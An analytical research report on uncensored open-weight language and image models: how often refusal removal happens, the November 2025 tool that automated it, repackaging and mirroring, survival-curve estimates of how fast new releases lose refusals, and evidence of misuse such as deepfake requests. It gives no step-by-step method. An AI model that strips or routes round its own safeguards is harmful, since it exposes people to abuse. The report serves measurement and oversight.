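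Download counts are a poor guide to how capable these models are. On the list compiled by Lin and colleagues, GPT-Neo-125M, an old base model with 125 million parameters, has 5.7 million downloads. WizardLM-13B-Uncensored is about a hundred times larger and among the ten most liked models on the list, but it has fewer than 2.6 million downloads. Age and automated downloads probably explain part of the difference. A fair test would compare quality and downloads among uncensored models of similar size and age, but none seems to exist yet.

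### Predicting a model's scores from its relatives

An analyst looking for the most capable uncensored models could instead estimate each model's ability from its relatives. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) tested such estimates on 2,934 models from a public leaderboard. Its simplest method averages the results of a model's closest relatives.

A more elaborate method also uses patterns in which questions each model gets right. It assigns a list of numbers m to each model and x to each question, and predicts the probability that model u answers question i correctly as

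p = σ(mᵤ · xᵢ),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. While fitting these numbers to known results, it adds the penalty

½ λ Σ Aᵤᵥ |mᵤ − mᵥ|².

Here Aᵤᵥ is 1 if either model is the other's parent and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the numbers for parents and children similar, so results from a thoroughly tested model also improve the predictions for its relatives.

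The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores, where 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Within the Qwen2.5-7B family | Across all families |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage and answer patterns | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Size and model type, without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Lineage clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.579 leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The correlation of 0.719 within one family comes from only 18 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Simple averaging probably works better across families than within one because families differ a lot in overall ability.

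Some abilities also pass from parent to child more reliably than others. In the Qwen family, the correlation between a model's score and the average score of its relatives was 0.612 for multi-step reasoning and 0.433 for difficult science questions, but only 0.175 for following instructions. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following much more than specialised knowledge.

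The study didn't test refusals, but refusals probably behave more like instruction-following, since a short fine-tune can remove them. If so, lineage predicts what a model knows better than it predicts whether the model will refuse. The method treats all kinds of derivation alike. A version that predicts compliance rates should link a GGUF copy closely to its parent and a fine-tune only loosely.

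### Estimating compliance along a chain

The measurements above allow a rough estimate for the Alder family. Suppose someone makes Alder-Uncensored by direct removal, merges it with Alder-Clinic to make Alder-Blend, and then compresses Alder-Blend to a 4-bit GGUF file. Nobody has tested any of these models.

Alder-Uncensored gets the average for direct removal, 68%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between models. Alder-Clinic gets 12.5%, the average for the refusing parents in that group, with a standard deviation of 10 points because its medical training may have weakened its refusals. Using the shares of 0.6 for Clinic and 0.4 for Uncensored from the earlier merge example, the expected compliance of Alder-Blend is

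0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 68 ≈ 35%.

The merging step adds its own error. The merges by Choudhary and colleagues missed the midpoint of their parents by 10 to 41 points, so 25 points is a reasonable standard deviation. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

(0.6 × 10)² + (0.4 × 20)² + 25² = 725.

The square root gives a standard deviation of about 27 points. Compression to a common GGUF format might contribute another 5 points, which would raise the sum of squares to 750 and leave the standard deviation at about 27.

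| Model | Expected compliance | Standard deviation | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Uncensored | 68% | 20 points | 28–100% |
| Alder-Blend | 35% | 27 points | 0–89% |
| Alder-Blend, 4-bit copy | 35% | 27 points | 0–89% |

The standard deviations are partly guesses, but even if they were somewhat smaller, the estimate for the merge would be nearly useless, because Alder-Blend could refuse almost everything or almost nothing. Testing Alder-Uncensored first would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the merging.

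Inference works much better for compressed copies. If Alder-Uncensored complies with 68% of 55 test requests, the standard error is about 6 points. Combining this with an independent uncertainty of 5 points for compression gives a standard deviation of about 8 points for its 4-bit copy, or a two-standard-deviation range of 52% to 84%. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore test originals and merges directly and infer the behaviour of their GGUF copies. This would avoid most of the testing, because most uncensored repositories are compressed copies.

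## How fast uncensored models are made, copied and mirrored

The number of uncensored repositories can rise because people uncensor more models or because they repackage the same ones more often. Uncensoring more models gives people new ones to use, while repackaging makes existing ones easier to run and harder to remove, so the two need separate counts.

### Production by month

Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored repositories on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, a 21-fold increase in 23 months. If growth was steady, the monthly number doubled every 5.3 months. About three quarters of all the repositories they found are compressed copies, and some of the rest are base models that never had refusal training. If the share of copies was the same in March 2025, about 220 of that month's 872 repositories were not compressed copies.

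Growth didn't continue at that pace. Doubling every 5.3 months would have brought more than 3,000 new repositories a month by early 2026. 10a Labs, whose list is about the same size, counted between 879 and 1,077 a month then. The lists' different definitions can hardly explain a threefold gap. March 2025 may also have been a peak, since Lin and colleagues collected data until 1 July 2025 but report the growth only up to March.

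*Uncensored AI in the Wild* supports this reading. Sokhansanj found that growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and slowed in 2025, which he attributes to a shortage of notable new base models. He also sees jumps in uploads after major releases. This is plausible, but he compared release dates with a graph by eye, and at least one of the dates is doubtful. The paper dates Qwen2, the second generation of Alibaba's models, to mid-2023, but Lin and colleagues date the first-generation Qwen 7B to August 2023.

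Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags for removed safeguards in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This count misses the many uncensored models that are recognisable only from their names or cards, so it doesn't indicate a decline from March, when 10a Labs found about twice as many.

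### A tool that automated the work

Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of its internals or a round of training. A free tool then reduced the work to a single command. The tool's release is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers compare what happened before and after. 10a Labs sorted the original models by publication date.

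| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| Originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| Share made with the tool | none | 55.5% in November, 54% in early 2026 |
| Accounts with at least one original, by the end | about 640 | over 1,055 |

The monthly rate rose 3.8-fold. The clearest evidence that the tool contributed comes from the first month, November, when people used it to make 132 originals, or 55.5% of that month's output. They made about 106 by other means, slightly more than the earlier average of 89, so the tool evidently added to the usual production instead of replacing it.

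The other originals also increased in later months. If the tool's share was about 54% throughout, it produced roughly 183 of the 338 originals a month, and other methods produced 155. Labelled use of the tool would then account for roughly three quarters of the increase over the whole period, compared with almost nine tenths of the increase in November. The tool's true share could be higher, because 21% of all originals in the study don't indicate the method used and another 17% mention only a general type. People may have made some of these with the tool.

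A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Growth of the hub as a whole is an unlikely cause, since monthly additions showed no clear acceleration. New base models are a more plausible one. If several popular families came out that winter, people would have uncensored more models even without the tool, and 10a Labs didn't adjust for this.

The search method may also favour the later period. The tool's name has become a common tag, and Stokel-Walker's count includes it. A model with that tag is easier to find than one modified by hand and described vaguely, so a keyword search probably catches a larger share of recent originals.

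Deletions also exaggerate the rise, because older uploads had more time to disappear before 10a Labs collected the data. Rahman and colleagues recorded deletions amounting to about 1.3% of the hub a month. That rate would create a false 1.2-fold rise between the two periods even if uploads were constant, so the true rise would be about 3.2-fold. At 5% a month, the false rise would be 1.9-fold and the true one 2.0-fold. Deletions could explain the entire jump only if about 11% of uncensored originals disappeared every month, which would remove more than three quarters of them within a year. Steady deletions would also produce a gradual rise, not one that starts suddenly in a particular month.

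Comparing uncensored originals with ordinary fine-tunes of the same base models would help separate these causes, because new releases and most changes in the hub would affect both groups, while the tool would affect only the uncensored originals. If ordinary fine-tunes had increased 1.5-fold over the same period, the rise specific to uncensored originals would be 3.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.5-fold. The analyst would still need to adjust for differences in deletion and detection. On the present evidence, the tool probably caused a large part of the increase, but 3.8 is best read as an upper estimate of its effect.

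### More producers, and more models from each

10a Labs credit the tool with expanding the number of producers from about 640 to over 1,055, but their other figures suggest it can't have brought in all 415 newcomers. Users of the tool made an average of 4.6 models each. If people made about 54% of the 1,521 originals from the later period with it, the tool had roughly 180 users, some of whom had probably published uncensored models before. Even if they made every original in that period with it, it would have had only about 330 users. At the earlier pace of about 29 new producers a month, some 130 would have joined anyway.

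The tool's users seem more likely to keep publishing models. About 49% of them stopped after one, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because the tool's users had at most four and a half months to publish a second model. But a second model also takes them much less effort, so they may not be more committed.

Across all methods, 61% of producers published only one uncensored model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. One producer used the tool to cover 72 different base-model families in 79 days. Such an account can modify obscure models that nobody would have bothered to modify by hand. It can also make production look more popular than it is, since 72 uploads may come from one person working through a list.

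### Copies per original

10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. This ratio differs greatly between one producer and the rest.

| | Originals | Copies | Copies per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most copied producer | 192 | about 1,800 | 9.4 |
| All other producers | 3,279 | about 6,360 | 1.9 |
| Total | 3,471 | 8,164 | 2.4 |

This producer made 5.5% of the originals, and other accounts made 22% of all copies from its models. A commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored version of one of Mistral's models, and community accounts published 73 copies of that single version.

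The average of 1.9 copies per original may not be typical, because a few heavily copied models could produce it even if most originals have one copy or none. 10a Labs doesn't publish the full distribution. One account may also publish the same model in several formats, so the number of copies isn't the number of people who chose to copy a model. For studying how easily people can run these models, the share of originals with at least one copy would be more useful than the average.

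The average also understates how many copies an original eventually gets. About 44% of the originals appeared in the last four and a half months of the study, so people had little time to copy them. If these newer originals had one copy each on average, the older ones had about 3.4. An analyst could remove this effect by counting only the copies each original received in its first 90 days and leaving out originals younger than that.

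Copies rarely have copies of their own, since almost no quantized models have recorded derivatives. Typically, a few copies are attached directly to an original, so the number of new copies depends mainly on how many originals are available and how many of them copiers process.

### A few accounts make most of the copies

The people who uncensor models are mostly not the ones who repackage them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that uncensored models and 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the accounts that uncensored models also made copies. The uncensoring is spread fairly widely across accounts, but three accounts made 52% of all copies.

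The largest producer made 2,905 copies, or 36% of the total, using a partly automated system that takes public requests and has attracted about 3,000 discussions. The second made 936 and chose its models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. The third made 364 while converting more than 26,000 models of all kinds. It describes itself as part of the same team as the first, so the two may not be fully independent.

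Concentration alone is weak evidence about intent, because an account that converts every model will repackage uncensored ones too. 10a Labs tried to measure selectivity by the share of each account's output that is uncensored, but its figures need checking. It reports 6% for the third account, although 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%.

Sokhansanj found a similar concentration six months earlier but did not separate producers from copiers. The 8,608 repositories he studied came from 1,303 accounts. The largest account hosted 18.5% of the repositories, and the 20 accounts with the most downloads hosted 54%. Downloads were even more concentrated than repositories.

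| Accounts, ranked by downloads | Share of recorded downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

The first of these figures, 60.6% of downloads for five accounts, comes from the paper's table and fits the rest of the results, but two incorrect versions also circulate. The paper's abstract attributes over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of providers, which would be 65 accounts. Sokhansanj can't have meant that, since 20 accounts already have 85.8%. 10a Labs then quote the figure as the top 5% of producers accounting for 60% of the models, rather than of downloads.

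### Which base models people strip

10a Labs traced 1% of new repositories to Chinese base models in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since ranged from 43% to 51%, so Chinese and Western models are now roughly equal as sources. Over the whole period, 57% of the modified models came from Western families and 38% from Chinese ones. The rest came from other countries or were of unknown origin.

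Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin entries, and Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western ones, ahead of Google's Gemma (17%) and Mistral's models (15%). In Sokhansanj's data, Qwen's share of uncensored repositories rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards. Gemma's share rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, and the share of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%.

The simplest explanation is that people uncensor whatever good models are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models, and notes that in August 2025 a Qwen model was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a popular site that ranks models by users' votes. 10a Labs also considers availability a likelier explanation than a preference for Chinese models. One of the leading producers takes 61% of its base models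 from Chinese families, but two others take 83% and 69% from Western ones.

Copies may exaggerate the shift toward Chinese models. The quarterly percentages cover all repositories, including repackaged copies, and the producer that prefers Chinese models had its originals copied 1,800 times. If 61% of those copies are of Chinese models, as with the originals, this producer and its copiers account for about 1,200 of the roughly 4,700 Chinese-origin repositories, or a quarter. A chart of originals alone would show more clearly which models producers choose to uncensor.

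Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's share fell because its safeguards are unusually hard to remove. Lower overall demand for Phi models would have the same effect. An analyst could help distinguish these explanations by dividing the number of uncensored originals from each model family by the number of its ordinary fine-tunes. If Phi had as many ordinary fine-tunes as before but fewer uncensored originals, Sokhansanj's explanation would become more plausible, though the data would still omit failed attempts that nobody uploaded.

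### Mirrors on other platforms

Uncensored models also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the models on their list and found 3,826 of them, or 33%.

| Platform | Models found |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

These add up to 4,305 because some models are on more than one platform. OpenCSG and ModelScope host 96% of the listings. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, yet Lin and colleagues found 1,670 entries from their list there. Some of these entries may be base models, which companies have ordinary reasons to host.

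The researchers searched for the names of models and their authors, so they would have missed renamed copies. The mirrored models' cards stated that they came from Hugging Face, but many of the platforms hosting them import models in bulk, and the study doesn't report what share of ordinary models those platforms carry. If OpenCSG and ModelScope mirror a third of all popular language models, the 33% is what we should expect, but if they mirror only 5%, people must be selecting uncensored models. A random sample of ordinary models, matched by age and downloads, would settle this.

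Mirrors matter most after a removal. After 10a Labs had collected their data, the account that made 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Without them, the average falls from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. 10a Labs write that the account's copies persist across the ecosystem, but they don't report how many of the 936 have a duplicate elsewhere. That number can't be worked out from the average, because the account may have been the only one to repackage some originals. An analyst would have to check, for each lost copy, whether the hub still holds its original or another copy, and whether a mirror has either.

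Removing one uncensored model from a hub can have little effect. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an uncensored version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had advertised this version for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same uploader on the hub, and one from a different account.

### How soon a new release loses its refusals

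To find out how long a particular model stays unmodified, an analyst needs the delay between the base model's release and its first uncensored derivative, which can't be worked out from production rates. Nobody seems to have measured this delay systematically for models released in 2025 or 2026. 10a Labs and Sokhansanj have the necessary upload dates, but neither calculates it.

Existing counts give loose limits on how quickly uncensored models appear. Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, and by 9 September Sokhansanj had found 429 uncensored repositories from that generation. The first therefore appeared within about 19 weeks of the release, and probably much sooner, since 429 repositories in that time averages more than three a day.

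*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that nine of the ten base models it studied already had public derivatives with their refusals removed. For the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, the search found none by a third party. The ten models weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The result also doesn't include the dates of the first derivatives, so it can't show whether they took days or years to appear.

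The best-documented case is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A start-up launched a version without refusals on 31 August, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights on about 28 August, three days before the start-up's launch.

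This version would not appear in a lineage graph of the hub, however. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the start-up runs the model itself and sells access to it, without offering the weights for download. The takedown in early October shows that an uncensored derivative had appeared on the hub by then, within about five weeks of the planned release. An uncensored version of the same model therefore took three days to become available through paid access and at most about five weeks to become available for download.

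The case also shows why the starting date matters. Counting from the announcement would have added 14 days to both answers. For Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it would add 11. Moonshot announced the model and offered it as an online service on 16 July 2026, but released the weights only on 27 July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Outsiders can't remove refusals from weights they don't have, so the count should start when the weights become available. The paper recommends recording when each model is announced, when online access starts, when the weights are released, and when a particular kind of user can run it.

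Anecdotes like this one show that the delay can be as short as a few days. They don't show the average delay, because journalists write about powerful models that someone strips quickly and not about models that nobody strips for a year.

### Estimating the delay with a survival curve

Leaving out models that nobody has stripped yet creates the same bias in a systematic study. The standard solution comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a trial ends. Their final survival time is unknown, but it must be longer than the time observed so far. A base model with no uncensored derivative on the day of the snapshot provides the same kind of partial information, and statisticians call such an observation censored. (This has nothing to do with censorship of a model's answers.)

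The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the share of base models that remain unstripped t days after release:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all days tᵢ up to t.

Here dᵢ is the number of models that get their first uncensored derivative on day tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still under observation and had no such derivative just before that day. If observation of a model ends before it gets one, the model is excluded from later nᵢ but isn't counted in dᵢ.

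Suppose an analyst follows ten model releases. Six get an uncensored derivative after 1, 3, 3, 6, 15 and 45 days. The other four have none when observation ends 10, 30, 120 and 200 days after their release.

| Day | Still under observation (n) | Stripped that day (d) | Share still unstripped, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 5 | 1 | 0.48 |
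| 45 | 3 | 1 | 0.32 |

On day 15, for example, only five models are left, because one of the six that survived day 6 dropped out on day 10. One of the five is stripped, so S falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × 4/5 = 0.48. The median delay is the first day on which S drops to one half or less, which here is day 15. Using only the six stripped models would give a median of 4.5 days, less than a third as long.

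Ten releases are too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of S on day 15 is 0.16, so the true share of unstripped models could be anywhere from about 16% to 80%. About a hundred independent releases would narrow this range to roughly ten points on either side of the estimate. Models from the same family that come out on the same day add less information, since the person who strips one will often strip them all.

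The choice of releases matters more than the formula. The analyst should first list all chat models that meet a fixed standard, such as having refusal training and coming from an established developer, and only then look for derivatives. If the analyst started from uncensored models and looked up their parents, the sample would include only base models that somebody had already stripped of refusals, and S would always fall to zero.

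If the hub has deleted a base model's first uncensored derivative, or the uploader didn't name the parent, the analyst finds a later one and the delay looks too long. False labels make the delay look too short, and about one in five of the supposedly uncensored models that Hurtado examined still refused. The analyst should therefore test the earliest candidate for each base model and move on to the next if it still refuses. This takes far fewer tests than checking every derivative.

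A developer may create a private repository days before publishing the weights, so the creation date on the hub can be earlier than the release. A dated announcement that the weights are available is a safer starting point for measuring elapsed time.

The same data would provide a better test of the November 2025 tool than monthly totals do. Let h(t) be the chance that a model still unstripped after t days gets its first uncensored derivative on the next day. The Cox model, another standard method from medical statistics, estimates

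h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h₀(t) is the rate without the tool, and x is 0 on days before its release and 1 afterwards. If exp(β) came out at 2, models of the same age would be losing their refusals twice as fast as before. A model that came out on 1 September 2025 and stayed unstripped until December would contribute 61 days to the period before November and the rest to the period after it. A burst of new base models would add more models to the sample without automatically raising h(t), so this comparison would be less sensitive to it than the count of 338 originals a month.

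A second curve could show the time from each original to its first compressed copy. This delay may matter more for large models, because most people can't run a large uncensored model until someone compresses it enough to fit on their computer.

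## From copies to use and harm

A compressed copy lets people run an uncensored model at home, but it doesn't show that anyone did, or why. The graph's only clue to purpose is what uploaders write. Lin and colleagues searched the records of their 11,598 models for terms that describe a function. Uploaders advertised about 44% of the models for uncensored answers in general, 30% for adult role-play and 20% for adult storytelling, but far fewer for unrestricted coding (7%) or offensive cybersecurity (3.6%). These shares include compressed copies, and they reflect what uploaders expect people to want. Evidence of how people use the models must come from downloads, applications, criminal markets and records of abuse.

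### Why downloads are not users

Software that fetches models automatically accounts for many downloads of old models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download a small old model that hardly anyone uses. Counting at most one download per user per day removes only some of these downloads. A server that reloads a model ten times a day for a month adds about 300 downloads to the raw total and still adds about 30 to the corrected one.

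The study therefore also applies a one-year window, which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This would greatly change the totals for uncensored models. The four GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on the list by Lin and colleagues have 30 million downloads, about a sixth of the list's total. The hub dates all four to March 2022, so the window would exclude their downloads after March 2023. But the window can exclude real use. The uncensored model that Lin and colleagues found in the most web services (18) is a 2023 derivative of Llama 2, and none of its downloads in 2025 would count.

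A user's post on Hugging Face's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports that the public all-time download total sometimes falls from one day to the next. If so, subtracting an earlier saved total from a later one can undercount the downloads in between, or even give a negative number.

Downloads from mirrors don't appear in the original repository's count. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that in May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people. Users organised to save the models, and by July they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The copies had names like "Test model", so a keyword search of the hub would miss them. People found them through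 a separate website that linked each deleted model to its new location. Comparing file hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents, would also find them, because renaming a file doesn't change its hash. Compressing a model changes its hash, so this method works only for exact copies.

Download counts also understate use when people reach a model through a hosted service. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users that ran two uncensored models under new names. At least 183 accounts on the service's discussion server reported paying for a membership. The hub might have recorded only a few downloads for the whole service.

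Data from companies that run models for others can fill some of this gap. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many different models. They found that use of open-weight models was substantial and that creative role-play was unusually popular. But OpenRouter isn't representative, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected it as a general measure because its users and models are limited and its figures favour models that aren't available through other online services. The traffic also includes role-play on ordinary models, so the popularity of role-play can't show how much people use uncensored ones.

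### Applications on GitHub

An application is better evidence of use than a download, because somebody has built something around the model. Two studies of such projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, reached very different conclusions about how many are malicious.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | model names, application terms, topic tags and known accounts | model names |
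| Repositories found | 44,705 | 1,045 |
| Applications kept | 1,643 | 229 |
| Classified by | a language model, once | two security professionals |
| Classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | 14 (6%) |
| Adult role-play or storytelling | 92 (5.6%) | 14 (6.1%) |

The gap can't be due to chance, because with 14 of 229, the true share in the population that Lin and colleagues sampled is probably between 4% and 10%.

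The last row is more informative. All 14 projects that Lin and colleagues classed as malicious were for adult role-play or storytelling, and they found none for hacking. Such projects make up almost the same share of the 10a Labs collection, which has 92 of them. Even if 10a Labs counted all 92 as malicious, at least 319 of its 411 malicious projects must be of other kinds. Its 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators could account for most of those, but at least 53 would still have to come from other categories, such as general chatbots.

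There are three plausible reasons why 10a Labs found so many more:

- **The search.** Lin and colleagues treated hacking assistance as malicious when they studied web services, so they would probably have done the same on GitHub if they had found any. Searching only for model names may have missed projects that 10a Labs found through application terms and topic tags.
- **The date.** Lin and colleagues published in August 2025, while 10a Labs collected data until March 2026. People were creating 140–188 of these applications a month by late 2025, compared with about 30 in mid-2024, so many of the projects in the larger study didn't exist at the time of the smaller one.
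- **The classifier.** As with its models, 10a Labs did not check these labels by hand. If the true share were 6% and the classifier found every malicious project, it would need to mislabel only one in five of the others to reach 25%. A language model could easily make this mistake with a legitimate security-testing tool whose author describes it in dramatic terms.

The human reviewers were more careful and agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their definition of "malicious" is still open to dispute. Many people would call erotic fiction distasteful rather than malicious, and if the definition covered only crime, the malicious share in the smaller study could be close to zero. One of the 14 projects that study counted as malicious imitates Hitler and runs on a small base model that never had refusal training.

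10a Labs classed the other 75% of its projects as "ambiguous", although 16% of all the projects are for document processing. It also included projects that only recommend an uncensored model. Together, the studies best support the conclusion that most of the applications have no clearly malicious purpose. Two people could label a random sample of the 1,643 projects under both definitions to estimate how many are clearly malicious.

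Most of the projects also seem to have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these projects have about 11,600 stars in total, or about 7 each. The 109 projects that use models from one prolific producer have 4,264 of these stars, so attention is concentrated on a small part of the collection. Some applications reach people who would never install a model. 10a Labs found 110 repositories that mention Telegram, often because they run a chatbot there that anyone can message, but it couldn't count their users.

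### Easy installation and the number of uploads

Growth in applications followed ease of installation more closely than the supply of models. It sped up in mid-2025, months before the November release of the tool that automated refusal removal. 10a Labs link the growth to Ollama, a program that lets people install a model from its own registry with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 499 applications (30%), and 10a Labs attribute this mainly to the family's presence in Ollama's registry.

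This is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence is only a match in timing. Ollama is popular for running ordinary models too, so 43% might be typical of all software that runs language models at home. Coding assistants also improved in 2025, which could have increased the number of GitHub projects of every kind. Comparing these applications with ones built on ordinary open-weight models would help. If the number of ordinary applications grew as fast and they mentioned Ollama as often, the growth would have little to do with uncensored models in particular.

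A count of new repositories on Hugging Face is a poor guide to new applications. An uncensored model with modest download numbers may be the default in hundreds of programs. Analysts should record when each model enters a registry as well as when it appears on the hub, because the hub's figures don't include downloads from the registry.

### Web services and underground forums

Commercial services provide stronger evidence of demand, since running them costs money. Lin and colleagues began with 853 web applications from directories of AI tools and narrowed them to 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They checked settings pages and user discussions and monitored network traffic, but could identify the underlying models for only 65 of these. Fifty-two of those 65 used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

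Adult role-play was again the most common purpose, offered by 37 services. Another 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered hacking help or malicious code, and 8 offered adult storytelling, with some services in more than one group. About 71% also offered ordinary or closed models. The total of 52 is a minimum because 123 services kept their models hidden. But the researchers selected services that advertised uncensored text, so the high share among the 65 can't be generalized to all AI services.

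Lin and colleagues classify 57 applications as malicious, of which 43 are web services and 14 are GitHub projects. Their abstract mentions "hundreds of malicious applications", which fits only if it includes all 281 web services and GitHub projects, most of which they considered harmless.

They also searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models. They found 16,106 listings, but only 32 proved relevant after filtering and a manual check. Twenty of these promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the paid products. The listings mention 61 different models, so at least some people in criminal forums know about the hub's uncensored models and recommend them to others.

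The size of the trade is harder to infer from these listings. Sellers can hide which model they use, as the role-play service did, so a search for model names will miss some products. On the other hand, an advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the product or that it worked. Sellers advertise at least two of the products as running on GPT-J, an old base model with no refusals to remove. Criminals therefore had a usable starting point before anyone began removing refusals from modern chat models, although newer models are far more capable.

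None of this evidence connects an uncensored text model to a particular victim. For image models, researchers have come much closer.

### Harm from image models

Image models need a slightly different analysis. Widely used open image models such as Stable Diffusion have few built-in safeguards, so people often don't need to remove any. Instead, they add an ability, typically with an adapter trained to reproduce one person's face and body. A lineage graph records this as an adapter edge, the same type it uses for a watercolour painting adapter.

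*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar number, 33,804 adapters tagged as depicting a real person, or 15% of its dataset. In a smaller set that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% of the models of real people targeted women. One account had published 975 of the models tagged "Celebrity", while half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one.

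These counts show that the models were available, but not that people abused them. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, but some of the models may also have had harmless uses. Hawkins and colleagues write that hub data can't show how many intimate images people made without consent.

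Requests show more about what people want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests on Civitai in which users offered to pay for a model or an image. About 62% asked for adapters, and 48% of all requests were sexual. Depictions of real people accounted for 323 requests, of which 289 targeted women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, though an adapter made for an innocent request can later produce sexual images. Some of the 323 requests came after the site banned them in August 2024.

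Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, observed attempts at abuse more directly. Hugging Face hosts both models and "Spaces", which are free demonstrations that run in a web browser. The researchers, working for the non-profit AI Forensics, set up their own image-editing Spaces, recorded users' requests for one week, and returned an error message instead of an image.

The researchers collected 1,081 different requests through Spaces they had not advertised as sexual, and 73% of the requests were sexual. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture (61% of all requests). About 95% of the people targeted in this way were women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The researchers also found that seven of the nine leading image-editing models complied when asked to undress an AI-generated person, and that only 3% of the popular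 Spaces they audited checked the output for explicit content.

These figures count requests, and the researchers can't tell how many people were involved because they recorded no user data. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, which would add to the total even with duplicates removed. Some of the pictures may have shown AI-generated people. The researchers consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because theirs had neutral names. But it could be too high for image editors in general if people whom other services had refused were especially likely to try an unfamiliar one.

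The strongest evidence comes from finished images and videos. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 41 days of posts from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of someone they name or show. Automated classifiers identified 15,902 AI-generated sexual images. The study also counted all 8,203 videos, for a total of 24,105 items, because more than 98% of a random sample of 200 videos were AI-generated sexual content.

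They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. These percentages are estimates, because they didn't measure the detector's accuracy at identifying the source model. The most common base for the models that forum users shared was a version of Stable Diffusion, which is consistent with these estimates.

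This evidence links actual abuse to a downloadable model family, but not to a particular node in the lineage graph, because the detector can recognise a base model but doesn't identify the adapter or repository. Bengio and colleagues draw a similarly broad connection, reporting that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

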